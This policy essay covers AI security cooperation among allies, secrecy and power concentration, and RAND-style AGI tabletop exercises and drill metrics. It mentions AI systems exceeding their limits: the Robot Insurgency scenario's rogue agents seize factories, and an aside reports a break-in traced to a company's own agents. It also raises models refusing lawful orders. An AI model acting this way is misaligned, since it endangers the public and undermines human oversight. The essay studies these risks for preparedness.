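Allies share test results, warnings about attacks and advice for defenders. For example, British and American testers assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. Allies are much less willing to share model weights, training methods, unfixed software flaws that their spies might want to use, or secret assessments of rivals. The United States marks some intelligence as off limits to all foreigners, including its partners in the Five Eyes alliance, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Private companies hold some of the most useful information and decide which foreign organisations get early access to a restricted model.

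Withholding technology from allies can do harm. British scientists helped build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Britain spent years developing its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained broad access to American nuclear information in 1958. An ally cut off from American AI might have to choose between developing its own and using Chinese open-weight models.

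Delay in sharing a warning with allies can do almost as much damage as refusing to share it. Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match the cyber abilities of frontier models. If officials took two months to clear a warning for release, allies would lose 29% to 50% of their time to prepare. Intelligence agencies already partly solve this problem by writing the less secret part of a report separately so that they can release it quickly. An AI warning could list what to fix and by when without revealing the source.

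Sharing also requires trust in the other side's security. Governments that want access to a dangerous model should expect its owner to ask how they will protect the weights. Small allies can offer something in return, such as specialist testers, data from their own networks or a site for joint exercises.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

Treating AI as a security matter can bring money and attention, but it tends to bring secrecy too. Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon consider borrowing from the rules for nuclear secrets, under which information can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. If applied broadly to AI, such rules could stop independent researchers from publishing flaws that defenders need to know about. Officials can also use secrecy to hide failures and exclude critics from discussions.

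The risk Bengio warns of, that someone might use superintelligence to seize power at home, is harder to deal with. A leader who wants to break the law normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. During the Soviet coup of 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. AI agents that could do the jobs of soldiers and officials might not refuse.

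Suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If AI allows 20 people to carry out the same plan, that chance rises to 82%. Limiting access to model weights makes theft less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice misuse.

Leaving the technology entirely to companies would not remove this danger, since their executives answer to even fewer people. Heavy regulation could also strengthen the largest companies if nobody else could afford to comply, and Fist and colleagues warn against a system that concentrates power in this way. A weakness of the current American arrangement is that Clayton runs both the intelligence agencies and the AI task force, so one official oversees much of the secret evidence and helps decide what the government does about it.

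One proposed safeguard is oversight by elected politicians. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee from both chambers, which could build expertise and question officials in secret. Congress had a joint committee on atomic energy from 1946 to 1977. It was powerful and well informed, but critics came to see it as promoting the industry it was supposed to oversee. A committee on AI could reduce that risk by rotating its members and employing technical staff who do not plan to work for AI companies.

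Whistleblowers can expose problems that a committee misses. California protects AI company staff who report catastrophic risks, but an employee with a security clearance could face prosecution for taking secret evidence to a journalist. Staff need a way to report to someone who is cleared to see the evidence and does not work for the people they are accusing.

A government can also require two officials from different institutions to approve the most dangerous uses of a model, and keep logs that neither can delete. This would slow an emergency response, and it would fail if the president can replace both officials. Developers could train models to refuse clearly illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that a large staff provides. But a government could demand a version that never refuses, as the argument over Claude suggests. A model might also refuse a lawful order in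 a crisis.

Laws that create new AI powers could also expire after a year or two unless Congress renews them. Basumallik and colleagues suggest this for detailed rules on autonomous weapons, mainly to keep them up to date. Expiry dates would also limit emergency powers, provided Congress reviews how officials used them before it votes on renewal. Lawmakers have often renewed such powers with little debate, so the law should require a public account of each use before the deadline.

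## Testing the plan with exercises

Governments can use tabletop exercises, in which officials discuss how they would respond to an invented crisis, to look for gaps in these arrangements before a real crisis exposes them. RAND runs a series of these exercises about AGI. In a post from about October 2025, Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios. A RAND web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the total in the hundreds.

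### How a "Day After" game works

RAND first used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation, then adapted it in the 1990s for attacks on information systems, as RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains. The AGI version lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in emergencies, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

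In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players then discuss what the president should do. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. They end by reviewing their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

Note-takers record the judgements players struggled to make, the capabilities they wished they had, and the response plans, or "playbooks", they needed. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. RAND chose this approach because it expects governments to make much of their AGI policy in response to crises. The short format makes it easy to recruit busy people, but it leaves little room for detail. With 14 players, each would have less than nine minutes to speak, even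 if none of the time went to briefing them.

### What players did in the American games

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game about a huge cyberattack. The game begins with 26 people dead in Los Angeles after an unknown attacker has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. A week later in the game, players learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

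Players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

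Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres. But when players asked what else to unplug, they had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was too broad to help them decide which systems to disconnect first. They wanted backup systems for infrastructure, a way to shut down particular machines, a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, and a response plan written before the crisis. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

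*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of an exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the capabilities they needed most. They debated whether restricting AI models or pursuing particular attackers would be more useful.

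In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks Washington for help. The scenario doesn't include an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. The players had the same briefing, so more intelligence about China might not have resolved their disagreement.

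Players gave their most aggressive advice in Cyber Surprise, which was also run six times. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, American spies discover that a Chinese AI is repairing the security flaws they use to enter Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecoms. They also hit Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence suggests that Beijing is involved but does not prove it. Many players wanted to sabotage the AI or use their remaining access before they lost it, although they lacked reliable information about what the AI could do.

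RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven further games in which China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs before physical attacks on AI infrastructure begin. Players had trouble telling protest from foreign sabotage in time to respond. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

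### A European government and its own AI champion

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France worked through a different crisis. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AISI and the Canadian institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had funded and promoted the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks.

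Acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The officials also had to rely on the company's own account of the model's risks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards, so any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, so they wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) had made a similar suggestion for cyber incidents in general. For example, a government might decide to convene the cabinet if five hospitals turn ambulances away within 24 hours. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* applies the same idea to mass job losses,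 recommending that lawmakers approve emergency fiscal measures beforehand, to start once losses cross a threshold.

The officials also found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings. They wanted to use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers, which a government can only do before it commits the money.

### What a game can and cannot show

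Games are good at exposing missing capabilities. If experienced officials need a list of systems to disconnect and nobody can produce one, one run is enough to reveal the gap. Games can also reveal disagreements that don't show up in a written plan, such as those about whether China would be an enemy or a partner.

Exercises cannot show how likely a crisis is, because their designers have already decided that it happens. A hundred runs of Viral Uplift would provide no evidence about the chance of an AI-generated pandemic.

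A "Day After" game also cannot show whether a response would work, because the designers write the second turn in advance. In Robot Insurgency, players who isolate every suspect data centre still find that the agents have spread around the world.

An opponent that reacts can partly solve this problem. In a July 2026 exercise, members of two congressional committees defended American transport against an AI agent playing Beijing in a simulated Taiwan crisis. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says the agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets, and won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent attacked West Coast ports first, then moved to logistics software that the Americans had left undefended.

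In the game, the attacks disrupted the ports for three to five days, but the exercise didn't test how quickly real ports recover. CSIS thinks the exercise showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing. But CSIS had no real Chinese decisions in the same crisis to compare with the agent's, so the exercise may have shown only that the agent was a resourceful opponent.

Repeating a game adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs wanted backup infrastructure. If those groups were a random sample, we could be 95% confident only that at least 47% of similar groups would want it, because at 47% there would still be about a 5% chance of four out of four (0.47⁴). Ten out of ten would raise the minimum to 74%. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and its economic report each cover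 26 games, but adding the totals could count some games twice, because both reports include the Business and Civil Society scenario over many of the same months.

### Who writes the crisis and who plays

A scenario's design strongly influences what players ask for. Robot Insurgency hid the attacker's identity, so unsurprisingly every group wanted better attribution. Its more useful finding is that the responses to different attackers were incompatible. Similarly, players in a game about a contagious virus valued biological surveillance highly, but they might have ranked it lower if the weapon had not spread from person to person.

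Players also discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, which may keep them from thinking of others. The best remedy is to have several people write versions of the exercise with different culprits and options.

Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a capability, such as rapid attribution, to see whether it helps. This would take many runs. Suppose three of four groups with the capability avoid blaming the wrong country, compared with one of four without it. Even if the capability made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 24% of the time.

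The choice of players also matters. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts filled the other 33. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 players. RAND invited some people because they had shown an interest in AI and others on the recommendation of earlier invitees, so probably few of the players thought AGI was a distraction.

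Smith and colleagues mention no players from AI companies or utilities, although the players' plans relied on both. Players can easily assume that a company will hand over its records when nobody in the room can refuse on its behalf. RAND has invited business leaders to other games, and *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five exercises to examine what companies and civil society could do themselves.

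Even the right people may behave differently in a game than in a real crisis. The players in Cyber Surprise who wanted to sabotage China's AI did not have to face real retaliation, and a real president might be more careful or more frightened.

### How to run one

A ministry can copy most of RAND's method for the price of an afternoon, with a few changes to make it a test of a particular plan:

1. Choose one plan and write down the assumption most likely to sink it, such as "we can identify the attacker within two days".
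2. Ask someone who did not write the plan to write the crisis, in two versions with different culprits. Choose between them by lot and don't tell the players which it is.
3. Invite the people who would do each job, including the deputies who cover nights. Add an AI company, a utility, an ally and somebody who doubts that AGI is near.
4. Have players write down their advice, and how sure they are, before each discussion. Otherwise the others may simply follow the minister.
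5. Allow about 45 minutes for each turn and half an hour to discuss what was missing. Use two note-takers who fill in the same form separately.
6. Within two weeks, give each gap an owner, a measure and a deadline.
7. Time the doubtful steps in a drill with real staff and equipment, then play the game again.

The drill in the last step matters most, because a tabletop exercise cannot show how long each action would take. When a player says "we ask the company for its logs", the facilitator can only guess when the logs would arrive.

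### Measures a government can track

| Measure | When the clock starts and stops | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to attribute an attack | From the first alert until investigators identify the source | A fast answer may be wrong, so testers need cases where they know the culprit |
| Days a utility can run by hand | From disconnection until it misses its minimum supply | The drill takes place in mild weather with a full staff |
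| Days to patch | From the release of a fix until 95% of exposed devices have it | The utility leaves out devices that it cannot patch |
| Hours to reach a rival's leaders | From the decision to call until someone with authority replies | The other side knows the time of the test and is waiting by the phone |

Some figures already exist for comparison. OpenAI took nine days, or about 216 hours, to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. Players in Robot Insurgency, who had asked for faster attribution the year before, got their answer after a week. Australia's target for running systems by hand is three months.

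When officials test whether they can reach a rival, they should also count unanswered calls, because a rival may refuse a call, as China's defence minister did in 2023. A surprise test call could cause alarm, so the two sides could agree on a month for the test and leave the day and hour open.

Governments should measure the whole response as well as its parts. If a plan has five steps and each finishes on time 90% of the time, all five finish on time only about 59% of the time, assuming the delays are independent. Governments should also publish, or at least record, the worst result. An agency that usually identifies an attacker in 20 hours but once took 200 may take that long again when the attack is unfamiliar.

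### A plan that passes on paper

Suppose a government has 72 hours after a major cyberattack to decide whether to mobilise against China. It plans to get an AI company's logs, analyse them, and then ask the Chinese government for an explanation.

| Step | On paper | In a drill |
|---|---|---|
| Get the company's logs | 12 hours | 60 hours |
| Analyse them | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| Get a reply from Beijing | 12 hours | 12 hours |
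| Total | 60 hours | 108 hours |

On paper the plan finishes 12 hours before the 72-hour deadline, and everybody at the tabletop exercise approves it. The drill begins at 8 pm on a Friday. The company's engineers have the logs ready that evening, but its lawyers do not release them until 8 am on Monday. By the deadline, analysts have got through only a third of them, so ministers would have to decide on mobilisation without knowing whether the attacker was China or a stray AI agent.

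Faster analysis, which players in the games often request, would barely save this plan. Even if AI could read the logs instantly, the plan would take 72 hours, leaving ministers no time to discuss the answer. Calling Beijing at the start would help, but the other two steps would still take 96 hours. The easiest fix is to agree the legal terms in advance and have a company lawyer on call at weekends. If the logs then arrived within 12 hours, the original plan would work.

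A drill that began on a Tuesday morning might have missed the problem. Testers should therefore start drills at random times and repeat them whenever the company's lawyers or the ministry's staff change.

### Signs of an exercise held for show

An exercise is probably for show if the people who wrote the plan also write the crisis scenario and judge the result. Another sign is a facilitator who removes every awkward problem, for example by telling players to assume that the phones work. Ministers may give a speech at the start and leave junior staff to play their parts, so the people who would make the decisions never practise making them.

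The report written after an exercise is often more revealing than the exercise itself. It may praise cooperation and recommend "better coordination" without saying who must act. If the same gap appears in next year's report, the first exercise didn't get it fixed. A parliamentary committee can check progress by asking the government what share of the weaknesses found last year it has fixed, and by requesting the drill results that prove it. Some weaknesses have to stay secret, but the committee can review those in private.

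A perfect score should also raise suspicion. The plan may be good, or the organisers may have made the crisis too easy. They can find out by making it harder until the plan fails, perhaps by taking away the main supplier or starting the attack on a public holiday.
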